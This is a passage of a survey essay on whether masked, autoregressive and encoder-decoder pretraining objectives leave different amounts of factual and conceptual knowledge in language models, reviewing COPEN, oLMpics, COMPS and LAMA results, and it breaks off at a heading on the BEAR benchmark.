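# Do Masked, Autoregressive and Encoder-Decoder Pretraining Leave Different Amounts of Knowledge in Language Models?

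## Three pretraining objectives and two kinds of knowledge

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network learns to predict parts of a very large body of ordinary text from other parts. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The *pretraining objective* is the particular prediction task used at this stage, before developers adapt the model to a use such as translation or conversation.

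Three such tasks have shaped the field. Google's BERT (2018) learned to fill in hidden words. OpenAI's GPT models (the first in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019) learned to predict the next word. Facebook's BART and Google's T5 (both 2019) learned to restore damaged text. All of these models are now historical. Next-word prediction dominates today. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, although their own model brings back BERT's method in a new form.

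A model that reliably finishes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has in some sense stored a fact. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) traces the broad world knowledge of current models to the simple task of predicting words at very large scale. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of prediction task changes how much knowledge a model ends up with.

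### Tokens, parameters and attention

Models take in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Vocabularies split words differently. For example, *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that one version of BERT keeps "Togo" whole and another splits it in two. These differences make it hard to test two models on the same fact.

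*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network. BERT came in versions with 110 million and 340 million of them, while Nie and colleagues' 2026 model, iLLaDA, has 7.6 billion. The network has no separate store of facts, so these numbers hold whatever it retains from its training text. At each prediction, the training program computes a penalty called the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token (about 0.7 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred). It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

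*Attention* moves information between positions in a Transformer, the network design that all the models here share. For each position $i$, the network computes a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, $y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,x_j$, where the weight $w_{i,j}$ depends on the content of positions $i$ and $j$. Setting $w_{i,j}$ to zero prevents position $i$ from using position $j$. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the T5 paper, describes a *causal mask* as setting $w_{i,j}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so that no position can use anything to its right.

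### One sentence under three objectives

Take the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and suppose that each word is one token.

| Objective | Input | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Masked (BERT) | Marie Curie was born in ___ | Warsaw |
| Autoregressive (GPT) | the whole sentence, under a causal mask | Marie, Curie, was, born, in, Warsaw, each from the words before it |
| Denoising by span corruption (T5) | Marie Curie was (gap 1) Warsaw | (gap 1) born in (end) |
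| Denoising by text infilling (BART) | Marie Curie was (gap) Warsaw | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw |

*Masked language modelling* hides some tokens at random and trains the network to recover them from the words on both sides. In the table the hidden word happens to be the one that carries the fact. On another pass through the same text it might be "was". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of tokens for prediction. A picked token became a mask symbol 80% of the time and a random word 10% of the time, and in the remaining 10% it stayed as it was. They mixed the treatments because the mask symbol never turns up once the model is in use. Write $M$ for the random set of picked positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ for the sentence with those positions hidden. The loss is then

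$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathbb{E}_M$ for the average over random choices of $M$. The network predicts each hidden token separately, so if "Curie" and "Warsaw" are both hidden, its guess for one does not depend on its guess for the other.

*Autoregressive language modelling* predicts every token from the tokens to its left:

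$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the negative log-probability of the whole sentence. An autoregressive model therefore assigns a proper probability to any text, while BERT does not, and this difference makes it awkward to test both.

*Denoising* combines the two. One part of the network takes in a damaged text $\tilde{x}$ and another writes out a target $y$ from left to right:

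$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, \tilde{x})\Big].$$

T5 and BART differ in the target $y$. T5 drops 15% of tokens and replaces each missing run with a single numbered placeholder. Its target is only the missing runs, each preceded by its placeholder. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the target the entire original text. The gaps in the input have random lengths, averaging three tokens and sometimes zero, so the model must also predict how many tokens are missing. The paper notes that if the corruption destroys all the information in the input, the task becomes ordinary language modelling.

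### Counting the predictions

On a text of 1,000 tokens, GPT makes 1,000 predictions that count towards the loss, while BERT makes about 150. T5 also restores about 150 tokens, plus about 50 placeholders if the gaps average three tokens, as they do in the version of the task used in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022). BART makes 1,000 predictions, but most of the correct tokens are visible in the damaged text, and copying them teaches the model little factual knowledge.

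This could directly affect how well models learn facts. Each time GPT trains on the example sentence, it has to predict "Warsaw" from "Marie Curie was born in", and the resulting weight update strengthens that link. BERT has to predict "Warsaw" in only 15% of passes, and in only about 11% with both "Marie" and "Curie" left intact (0.15 × 0.85 × 0.85). If a fact occurs once in a corpus and training covers the corpus once, a masked model will usually never have to predict the key word.

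BERT, however, made about 40 passes over its 3.3 billion words, according to Devlin and colleagues. The chance that random masking misses a given word all 40 times is 0.85⁴⁰, or less than 0.2%. So the count should matter most where the corpus is too large for much repetition.

Evidence from the period is mixed on how efficiently masked modelling learns. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) attributes the method's heavy computation to its learning from only 15% of tokens. It instead replaces some words with plausible substitutes and trains the network to judge whether each token is the original. With equal computation, its small model scored 79.9 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against 75.1 for a matching BERT. But Devlin and colleagues found that masked training learned only slightly more slowly than left-to-right training, and scored higher almost from the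 start on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that masking 40% of tokens worked better than masking 15% for the large BERT. It attributes two effects to a higher masking rate: the model gets more predictions to learn from, but each is harder because less context remains. All the scores come from models fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks, so they are at best suggestive about the models' factual knowledge.

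### Objective and architecture

BERT and GPT differ in architecture as well as in prediction task. An *encoder-only* model such as BERT is one stack of layers in which every position attends to every other. A *decoder-only* model such as GPT is one stack with a causal mask, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. An *encoder-decoder* model such as BART or T5 has two stacks. The encoder attends to the whole input, and the decoder generates the output from left to right while also attending to the encoder's representations. Each architecture is usually trained with a particular objective but can be trained with others. For this reason, Xiao and Zhu classify pretraining tasks by objective. Wang and colleagues trained six combinations of architecture and objective.

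*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* varied the objective and the architecture separately on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage it is given. An encoder-decoder scored 80.9 after denoising and 76.0 after next-word prediction, while a single causal stack scored 61.1 and 53.8. Changing the objective moved the score by 5 to 7 points, and changing the architecture moved it by about 20. If the experiments had compared only the usual pairings, a denoising encoder-decoder and a next-word decoder, the gap would have been 27 points and could have been credited entirely to the objective. The encoder-decoder had twice the parameters, but that doesn't explain its higher score, since a version whose two stacks shared their weights scored 80.6.

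Model sizes are also hard to match, because a comparison between an encoder-decoder and a single-stack model can equalise parameters or computation but not both. An encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a single stack of 24 layers, but it uses about as much computation as a single stack of 12, since each token passes through only one of its stacks.

Training text also differs between models. Devlin and colleagues deliberately made the smaller BERT the same size as the first GPT, but GPT was trained on 800 million words of books, and BERT on the same books plus 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Any difference in their scores on a test of encyclopaedic facts would mostly reflect BERT's training on Wikipedia.

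### Masked diffusion

BERT cannot easily write text, because it predicts its missing tokens independently of one another. *Masked diffusion language models* keep its objective and remove this limitation by varying how much of the text they hide. For each passage the training program draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,M}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\Big].$$

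This is the same masked loss, averaged over all masking rates. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) links it to BERT by describing it as a weighted average of masked-modelling losses. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, contrasts LLaDA's variable masking rate with BERT's fixed one. At a rate near 1, the model must predict tokens with almost no context, as it does when it starts generating text from a row of masks. It fills in the tokens it is most confident about, treats them as context and continues until no mask remains.

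The weight $1/t$ has a convenient effect. On average the procedure hides half the tokens, and the weight compensates so that every token counts once in expectation, as in the autoregressive loss. In fact, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, explain, the formula equals the average loss of predicting the tokens one at a time in a random order. An autoregressive model learns a single order, left to right, and a masked diffusion model learns all of them at once. (In practice they drop the weight during training because the loss is then less noisy.)

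Their experiments also separate objective from architecture, since they built masked diffusion models both as a single stack and as an encoder-decoder. Nearly all large masked diffusion models now work in blocks of 4 to 32 tokens, going from left to right between blocks and filling in masks within each one. With blocks of one token this would be autoregressive modelling, so the two objectives are the ends of a scale. iLLaDA is at the masked end. Nie and colleagues trained it on 12 trillion tokens with attention in both directions throughout.

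### Facts and concepts

*Factual knowledge* concerns relations between particular entities, such as Kampala being the capital of Uganda. Researchers usually write these facts as triples of subject, relation and object (Uganda, has-capital, Kampala). *Conceptual knowledge* concerns what belongs to categories, what properties they have and how they nest. For example, a sparrow is a bird, and therefore an animal with feathers. The COPEN benchmark tests this kind of knowledge.

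The two kinds of knowledge might well respond differently to the objective. A fact about a minor town may appear in only a handful of sentences, with one or two tokens in each carrying all the information, so it matters how often training requires the network to predict those tokens. Evidence that sparrows are birds is spread over thousands of sentences about nests, wings and feeders, many of which never state it. Even if the objective skips 85% of the tokens in each pass, the network still has plenty of evidence from which to learn the concept. This is only a line of reasoning, but it suggests we shouldn't assume that a result for one kind of knowledge applies to the other.

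### How researchers test for knowledge

A *knowledge probe* tests what a model learned in pretraining, without giving it any source text. SQuAD is not a knowledge probe, because it gives the model a passage that contains the answer.

The oldest method in this literature is to have a model fill in a blank. LAMA, a probe from 2019, turns database triples into sentences such as "The capital of France is ___", which BERT-like models complete as they learned to do in pretraining. Wiland and colleagues object that the answer must be a single token, which rules out 32% of 194 country names for one version of BERT and 88% for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They also object that the method excludes GPT-like models, which cannot use the words after a blank.

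Their own method, the BEAR benchmark, ranks complete statements instead. The tester writes one sentence for each possible answer and asks which of them the model finds most probable. For the capital of Uganda, their worked example gives these log-likelihoods:

| Statement | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
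| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Kampala ranks first, so the model's answer counts as correct. If the logarithms are natural, the correct sentence is about two and a half times as probable as the runner-up.

For an autoregressive model the score is simply the chain-rule sum. A masked model has no such sum, and testers use a substitute, the *pseudo-log-likelihood*, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, write as

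$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

The tester makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens. This sum differs from the log-probability of the sentence because it counts the association between "Kampala" and "Uganda" twice, where the chain rule would count it once. One copy hides "Kampala" and leaves "Uganda" visible, and another does the reverse.

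Words made of several tokens cause a further distortion, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easier to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the plain formula inflates the scores of such words. Their remedy is to also hide the word's tokens to the right of the target token, and Wiland and colleagues adopt it.

Both methods are forms of *zero-shot probing*, since they leave the model unchanged. *Linear probing* also freezes the model but trains a small classifier on its internal vectors, for instance to name the category of the animal in a sentence. Success shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model would use it. *Fine-tuning* retrains all the weights on labelled examples. It usually gives the best scores but the least clear evidence of what the model learned in pretraining, because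 the model can also learn from the labelled examples, and two models that score the same afterwards may have differed widely before.

In *closed-book question answering*, the model has to write the answer to a question such as "Where was Marie Curie born?" using only its weights. This format is the closest to how people use language models. It is also the most demanding, because the question need not resemble any sentence in the training text and there are no options to choose from. A model could rank Kampala first of four options and still fail to produce it unaided. BERT can hardly attempt this format because it generates text so poorly.

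### The question and four answers to it

Differences in factual and conceptual knowledge between tested models may come from the three pretraining objectives, or from the models' size, their training data and the way the tests score them. One view is that no objective has an advantage, and that models of similar size and training end up with about the same knowledge. Another is that masked training stores more knowledge per parameter. Defenders of autoregressive training reply that knowledge should count only if a model can produce it when asked, and that next-word prediction leaves more of this knowledge. Others think the model family matters less than which words the training hides, so hiding whole names or informative phrases would increase a model's knowledge more than switching from GPT's design to BERT's.

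## The view that no objective has an advantage

The best evidence that no objective has an advantage comes from *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study of conceptual knowledge. They compared six models released between 2018 and 2021, two for each kind of objective, and concluded that no existing objective has a special advantage in understanding concepts. Some of their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

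### Three tasks from one tree of concepts

Peng and colleagues built a tree of 446 concepts. They took the common concepts in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and matched each one by hand to its entry in Wikidata, a similar database that volunteers edit. They then simplified the tree until it had 23 top-level concepts, such as Person, Place and Food, with the others nested beneath them. The tree covers 45 million Wikidata entities, and they used it to build about 24,000 questions for three tasks.

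In the similarity task, the model receives an entity and 21 candidates and has to pick the one that belongs to the same concept. For Inter Milan the answer is Pohang Steelers, because both are football clubs, even though texts mention Inter Milan with Milan far more often than with Pohang Steelers. Five of the 20 wrong candidates come from a neighbouring concept, for example birds if the entity is a mammal. Peng and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer from word association alone. To find them, they used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it.

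In the property task, a model judges whether statements such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" are true or false. Most of the false statements were made by replacing the concept in a true statement with a different one. In a stricter version, a model gets credit only if it judges a property correctly for every concept in a chain such as horse, mammal, animal. Raising young on milk is true of horses and mammals but not of animals in general, so the model must also judge the statement about animals to be false.

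In the context task, the model has to choose the level of such a chain that fits an entity in a particular sentence. For "Dolly is running on the grassland", the answer is "animal", because the sentence doesn't support a narrower concept.

Peng and colleagues used the concepts under 11 of the top-level headings for training questions and those under the other 12 for test questions. Fine-tuned models' scores depend heavily on this split. When they reshuffled the questions so that the same concepts appeared in both training and test sets, BERT's fine-tuned score on similarity rose from 27.3% to 63.4%.

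### The scores

BERT and RoBERTa are the masked models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are the autoregressive ones, and BART and T5 are the encoder-decoders. GPT-Neo is an open reimplementation of GPT's design by the research group EleutherAI. All six are in their "base" size, which for GPT-Neo means 125 million parameters. Each cell gives percent accuracy for zero-shot probing, linear probing and fine-tuning, in that order.

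| Model | Similarity | Properties | Properties, whole chain | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.8 | 50.0 | 7.2 | 27.7 |
| BERT | 20.3 / 16.1 / 27.3 | 49.4 / 61.6 / 68.1 | 22.5 / 24.2 / 23.2 | 37.6 / 34.3 / 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | 15.5 / 12.0 / 22.3 | 49.2 / 61.9 / 72.0 | 21.6 / 13.1 / 18.3 | 31.4 / 30.0 / 52.6 |
| GPT-2 | 7.9 / 4.3 / 20.1 | 51.5 / 64.8 / 70.4 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 32.3 / 34.5 / 54.2 |
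| GPT-Neo | 7.9 / 11.0 / 18.3 | 52.2 / 62.2 / 68.2 | 22.5 / 15.0 / 19.0 | 32.6 / 39.6 / 47.4 |
| BART | 14.4 / 8.4 / 21.0 | 48.7 / 58.5 / 68.2 | 20.6 / 10.5 / 16.7 | 33.6 / 43.7 / 51.3 |
| T5 | 15.2 / 4.9 / 27.9 | 55.9 / 66.9 / 72.5 | 22.5 / 18.0 / 18.0 | 42.3 / 24.7 / 53.2 |
| People | 79.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 85.6 |

The last row shows annotators with no linguistic background, and no model scored close to them on any task. Peng and colleagues judged the three types of objective to be "generally on the same level" and suggested that progress would need a new objective aimed at concepts.

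### How level are they?

The results on two of the tasks support the conclusion well. On properties, the two fine-tuned models for each objective average about 70% for masked models, 69% for autoregressive ones and 70% for encoder-decoders. On context the averages are 51%, 51% and 52%. Models with the same objective differ by more than that. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both autoregressive, have the best and the worst fine-tuned scores on context. The ranking also changes with the task, with BERT second on similarity and last on properties.

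BERT and RoBERTa share an objective and an architecture, yet BERT scores 5 points higher on similarity and RoBERTa 4 points higher on properties. Peng and colleagues suggest that the pretraining corpora may explain such gaps. That seems especially plausible for similarity, because they picked the entities that occur most often in Wikipedia, BERT's main source of text. RoBERTa's corpus was ten times larger and included a lot of news and other web text.

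The similarity results weaken this conclusion. After fine-tuning, scores ranged from 18.3% to 27.9%, with both autoregressive models at the bottom. They averaged 19%, compared with 25% for the masked models and 24% for the encoder-decoders. In zero-shot probing they scored 7.9%, about half the next-lowest model's score, although part of that gap depends on which words of the prompt Peng and colleagues scored. With the reshuffled questions, the masked models scored 61 to 63% after fine-tuning and the autoregressive ones 44 to 50%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that autoregressive models do worse on similarity, and note that earlier work on factual knowledge found the same, but they don't mention this in the main text's conclusion.

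T5's good results are hard to attribute to denoising. Google mixed supervised tasks into its pretraining, so T5 had already been trained to follow task instructions and answer questions using labelled answers. T5-base also has about 220 million parameters, twice as many as BERT. BART, the other denoising model, had neither benefit and scored lower than T5 on all the fine-tuned tasks.

Some of the ties in the table are uninformative. Five of the six models scored between 48.7% and 52.2% on properties in zero-shot probing, where guessing gives 50%. Their scores are level because the method extracted almost no knowledge from them. Linear probing has a similar problem. T5 scored at chance on similarity at every size up to 11 billion parameters, even though it scored highest once fine-tuned, so the linear scores probably depend a lot on how well the classifier suits the model.

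The whole-chain test has only 102 chains, so each chain accounts for about one percentage point. BERT's fine-tuned lead over BART, 23.2% against 16.7%, is about seven chains, and random variation in the choice of chains would move a score of 20% by about four points either way. Peng and colleagues wonder whether BERT carries properties down a hierarchy better while storing fewer of them, but the test is too small to tell.

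More generally, equal scores don't show that the objectives are equally effective, because unmatched training data can hide a difference as easily as create one. GPT-Neo's corpus was about 800 gigabytes and BERT's was 16. If the two models score similarly on properties, the objective may not matter, or masked training may have gotten as much out of a fiftieth of the text. COPEN's results can't show which explanation is correct.

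### Size

Peng and colleagues also tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 at several sizes. For the two largest T5 models they adjusted only the bias terms (the constants added inside each layer) instead of retraining all the weights, which would have cost too much. These are some of the fine-tuned scores:

| Model | Parameters | Similarity | Properties | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 27.3 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
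| BERT-large | 340 million | 29.5 | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-2 base | 124 million | 20.1 | 70.4 | 54.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 23.4 | 71.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 25.3 | 74.8 | 53.8 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 27.9 | 72.5 | 53.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 43.7 | 78.6 | 57.3 |
| People | | 79.5 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

T5 gained 16 points on similarity from a fiftyfold increase in size, more than the gap between the best and worst objectives at base size, but it was still 36 points below people. On context it gained only 4 points from the same increase.

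The table also compares BERT-large with GPT-2 medium, which is fairer than the base-size comparison because the two models have almost the same number of parameters. BERT-large is 6 points ahead on similarity, while GPT-2 medium is 2 points ahead on properties and 3 on context. The property lead is about as large as the variation between GPT-2 medium's own fine-tuning runs. So the evidence is roughly balanced overall but favors BERT on similarity. Larger autoregressive models don't close that gap, since GPT-2 XL has fourteen times as many parameters as BERT-base and scores lower. Without any fine-tuning, BERT-large reached 22.3%, not far from the 24.8% of a T5 thirty times its size.

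These models all date from 2018 to 2021 and are small by 2026 standards, so their gaps to human performance don't necessarily reflect the performance of current models.

### Errors that all six models share

The errors follow the same patterns across objectives, which may be better support for the view than the accuracies.

Peng and colleagues found that most of the fine-tuned models' mistakes on properties were false statements accepted as true, from 52.5% for GPT-Neo to 78.0% for BERT. They suspected that the cause was words that often occur together. A Wikipedia article about a temple, for example, mentions the World Monuments Fund and the preservation of painted decoration, and a model trained on such text might accept "Monuments are used for decoration". To check, they searched Wikipedia for the document that best matched each false statement and used the strength of the match as a measure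 of co-occurrence. All six models accepted false statements more often when the match was stronger.

On the context task, between 59% and 77% of each model's zero-shot errors matched the answer it gave with the sentence removed, which was the entity's usual concept. When an entity had several possible concept chains, at least 68% of the errors had the right chain but the wrong level, such as mammal for animal. On the similarity task, all the models ranked wrong candidates from neighbouring concepts above those from remote ones, and they separated animals from countries better than mammals from birds.

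This would be expected if conceptual knowledge comes mainly from the statistics of which words appear near which, since all three objectives learn from those statistics. It could also mean only that the same questions are hard for any model. The size of the effect does differ, and the autoregressive models separated near from remote concepts least sharply, consistent with their lower similarity scores.

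### Twenty-nine models on oLMpics

Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reached a broader conclusion in *Life after BERT*, finding that parameter count, dataset size, architecture and direction of reading did not predict scores on the oLMpics benchmark. They tested 29 models from eight families, covering all three objectives. In oLMpics, a model fills a blank by choosing from two or more given words. For autoregressive models, they instead compared the probabilities of the completed sentences, as BEAR later did.

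Three of the tasks show why. In age comparison, the model must say whether a 41-year-old is younger or older than a 42-year-old. In object comparison, it must say whether one object, such as a nail, is smaller or larger than another, such as a fork. In the taxonomy task, it must find the category that covers two things, such as "craft" for a ferry and a biplane. "Most frequent answer" is the score for always giving the most common correct answer.

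| Model | Age | Object size | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 50.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| BERT-large (masked) | 50.6 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa-large (masked) | 98.6 | 87.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (autoregressive) | 51.9 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| T5-XL (denoising) | 100.0 | 90.0 | 41.2 |
| T5 v1.1 XL (denoising) | 49.4 | 49.4 | 53.9 |

BERT and RoBERTa have the same objective and nearly the same design, but their scores on the age task differ by 48 points. The two versions of T5 differ by 51 points. Google pretrained version 1.1 without the supervised tasks used for the original, so this gap again suggests that those tasks account for some of the original T5's success, though the versions differ in other details too. Lialin and colleagues conclude that small differences in optimisation or masking strategy may matter more than the pretraining approach.

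Only the taxonomy task is really about conceptual knowledge. The 21 models that Lialin and colleagues could test on it scored between 41.2% and 53.9%, with all three objectives spread across that range, and larger T5 models did worse than smaller ones. This fits the view that no objective has an advantage, but the measurements are rough. They tested for an effect of size with at most four models per family and themselves call the results anecdotal. Their paper also gives two different scores for BART-large on age comparison, 86.0% in the main results and 49.4% in the appendix. This discrepancy affects their argument that dataset size does not explain RoBERTa's success, which relies on BART having been trained on the same text.

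They also found that BERT's accuracy on a small test of commonsense inference was 3% without a full stop at the end of the sentence and 52.9% with one. If punctuation alone can change a score that much, a five-point effect of the pretraining objective would be very hard to detect.

### COMPS and the inheritance of properties

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used a more controlled design but included no encoder-decoder models. It compared 22 masked and autoregressive models on 49,280 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model was correct if it gave the property ("can fly") a higher probability given the true concept than given the false one. For masked models, the score was a version of the pseudo-log-likelihood. Keeping the property fixed avoids comparing words of different lengths and frequencies, which distorts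 many fill-in-the-blank tests.

Models did well when the two concepts were unrelated, such as a bear and a bottle for the property "can breathe". With similar concepts, such as a walrus and a shark for "is a mammal", accuracy fell by up to 25 points. The best model on similar pairs was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, at 76%. The worst on unrelated pairs was GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, at 71%. Both are autoregressive models from EleutherAI. Accuracy rose with size in every family except BERT's. GPT-J's lead can't be attributed to its objective, since the largest masked models tested have only about 350 million parameters.

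A second test used made-up words to see whether models pass a property down from a known concept to a new one, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Average accuracy across models was 68.9%, about the same as on the plain sentences. When Misra and colleagues added a distracting sentence about another made-up word, the results for the two objectives diverged.

GPT-J correctly gave "has hooves" a higher log-probability when given only that a fep is a horse (−2.15) than when given that a fep is a dog (−3.39). But with the text "A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog.", it wrongly gave "has hooves" a higher log-probability for the wug (−3.09) than for the fep (−3.62). When the distractor was closest to the question, autoregressive models became less accurate as they grew, and GPT-J scored 26 points below chance. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was also below chance on a smaller sample.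 Distractors made masked models less accurate too, but their position made no systematic difference. Misra and colleagues think this is probably because masked models use context from both directions.

The result counts against the idea that the objective makes no difference, but it is weak evidence about how much knowledge the models hold. The effect remained when Misra and colleagues kept only the items where a model had already matched the property to the right concept in the plain sentences. On those items, the autoregressive models had the knowledge but failed to apply it to the right word in the prompt. GPT-J and GPT-3 are also several generations old.

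COMPS has since become part of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as little text as a child hears. For the 2025 track with a 10-million-word corpus, the organisers supplied a causal and a masked baseline, both built on a design called GPT-BERT. These two models are much more closely matched than GPT-2 and BERT. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (Edman and Fraser, 2025) lists COMPS scores of 52.8% for the causal model and 53.6% for the masked one. An untrained model scored 50.0%, so both baselines were close to guessing, and their similar scores can't show whether either objective has an advantage. Edman and Fraser also accidentally trained one model with the wrong batch size. Its loss spiked and never recovered, yet it scored 82.2%. They advise caution with COMPS scores at this scale.

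### Where masked models do lead

Studies had found similarity to be an exception before *COPEN*. According to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto trained a small classifier on models' internal vectors in 2021 to predict whether one word names a kind of another, as "robin" names a kind of bird. They used its predictions to rebuild part of WordNet, a hand-made hierarchy of English word meanings. Masked models generally did better than autoregressive ones on both tasks.

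Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found something similar with over 40 models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how well each item fits its category (a robin is a much more typical bird than a bat). They sorted each model's vectors for these items into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large scored 0.60, which equalled or beat decoder-only models up to a hundred times its size. The average across all models was about 0.55.

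Their explanation is that understanding and generation may need different kinds of representation. I would be careful about turning this into a claim about masked training, because the encoder group also included the text half of CLIP, which learns by matching captions to pictures. The encoders were also fewer and smaller than the decoders, and the training text was not matched. GloVe and Word2Vec, much simpler methods that predate the Transformer, came close to the best large models, so grouping words into broad categories may not require a large or complex language model. The encoders were again ahead on the finer question of which items are typical of their category, but most models' correlations with human ratings were below 0.2.

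## The view that masked training leaves more knowledge per parameter

Masked models led on COPEN's similarity task, which tests knowledge of concepts. They have also tended to lead on tests of factual knowledge, and some researchers take this as a sign that masked training leaves more knowledge in a network of a given size. The comparison has to be between models of the same size, because the best-known masked models are far smaller than the largest autoregressive ones.

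Masked training could plausibly leave more knowledge per parameter because a masked model uses the words on both sides of a gap. From the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", it can learn to predict "Kampala" from "Uganda", whereas an autoregressive model has to predict "Kampala" before it reaches "Uganda". But BERT makes far fewer predictions in each pass than an autoregressive model, which should slow its learning of facts. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

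### LAMA

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of how many facts existing models could recall without further training. Its items came from four sources. Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx supplied 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, such as a country's official language. ConceptNet supplied 11,458 common-sense statements, such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD supplied 305 questions, rewritten as statements with a blank, which the models had to complete without seeing the accompanying passage. A model scored a point if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 words found in every model's vocabulary.

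Petroni and colleagues tested two left-to-right models on LAMA, although Wiland and colleagues describe it as inapplicable to autoregressive models. They used each model's prediction based on the words before the blank. This works well when the blank ends the sentence, but in "Patrick Oboya plays in ___ position", BERT can use the word "position" and a left-to-right model can't. They left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the large version, and the small one answered under 1% of a set of real search questions correctly. They left out the first GPT because its vocabulary had no capital letters. So LAMA's original results, which helped give BERT its reputation for factual knowledge, include no GPT model.

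The table shows how often each model ranked the right word first, in percent. ELMo is an older design with two networks, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. The test used the average of their predictions.

| Model | Parameters | Words of training text | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairseq-fconv (left to right) | 324 million | 103 million | 2.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
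| Transformer-XL (left to right) | 257 million | 103 million | 1.6 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| ELMo 5.5B (both directions) | 94 million | 5.5 billion | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| BERT-base (masked) | 110 million | 3.3 billion | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large (masked) | 340 million | 3.3 billion | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| Most common answer | | | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | |

BERT-base beat both left-to-right models on all four sources with less than half their parameters, but it had also trained on 32 times as much text. The left-to-right models trained on a 103-million-word sample of Wikipedia, while BERT trained on all of English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Many of the facts in the test may never have appeared in the Wikipedia sample.

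ELMo's poor scores don't necessarily rule out this explanation, even though ELMo trained on more text than BERT, including Wikipedia. ELMo isn't a Transformer, and its older architecture probably accounts for much of its deficit. Transformer-XL beat it on T-REx by 11 points after training on about a fiftieth as much text. Petroni and colleagues note that they did not compare how well different objectives capture knowledge from the same text.

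A model can also get T-REx questions right by guessing common answers. Always giving a relation's most common answer scores 22.0%, more than any model except BERT. According to Wiland and colleagues, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, because Wikidata lists so many small islands there. BERT-large was somewhat more accurate when the answer had appeared often in its training text (a correlation of 0.20), but not when the subject had (−0.05). This suggests that some of its correct answers came from knowing which answers are common.

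### BEAR

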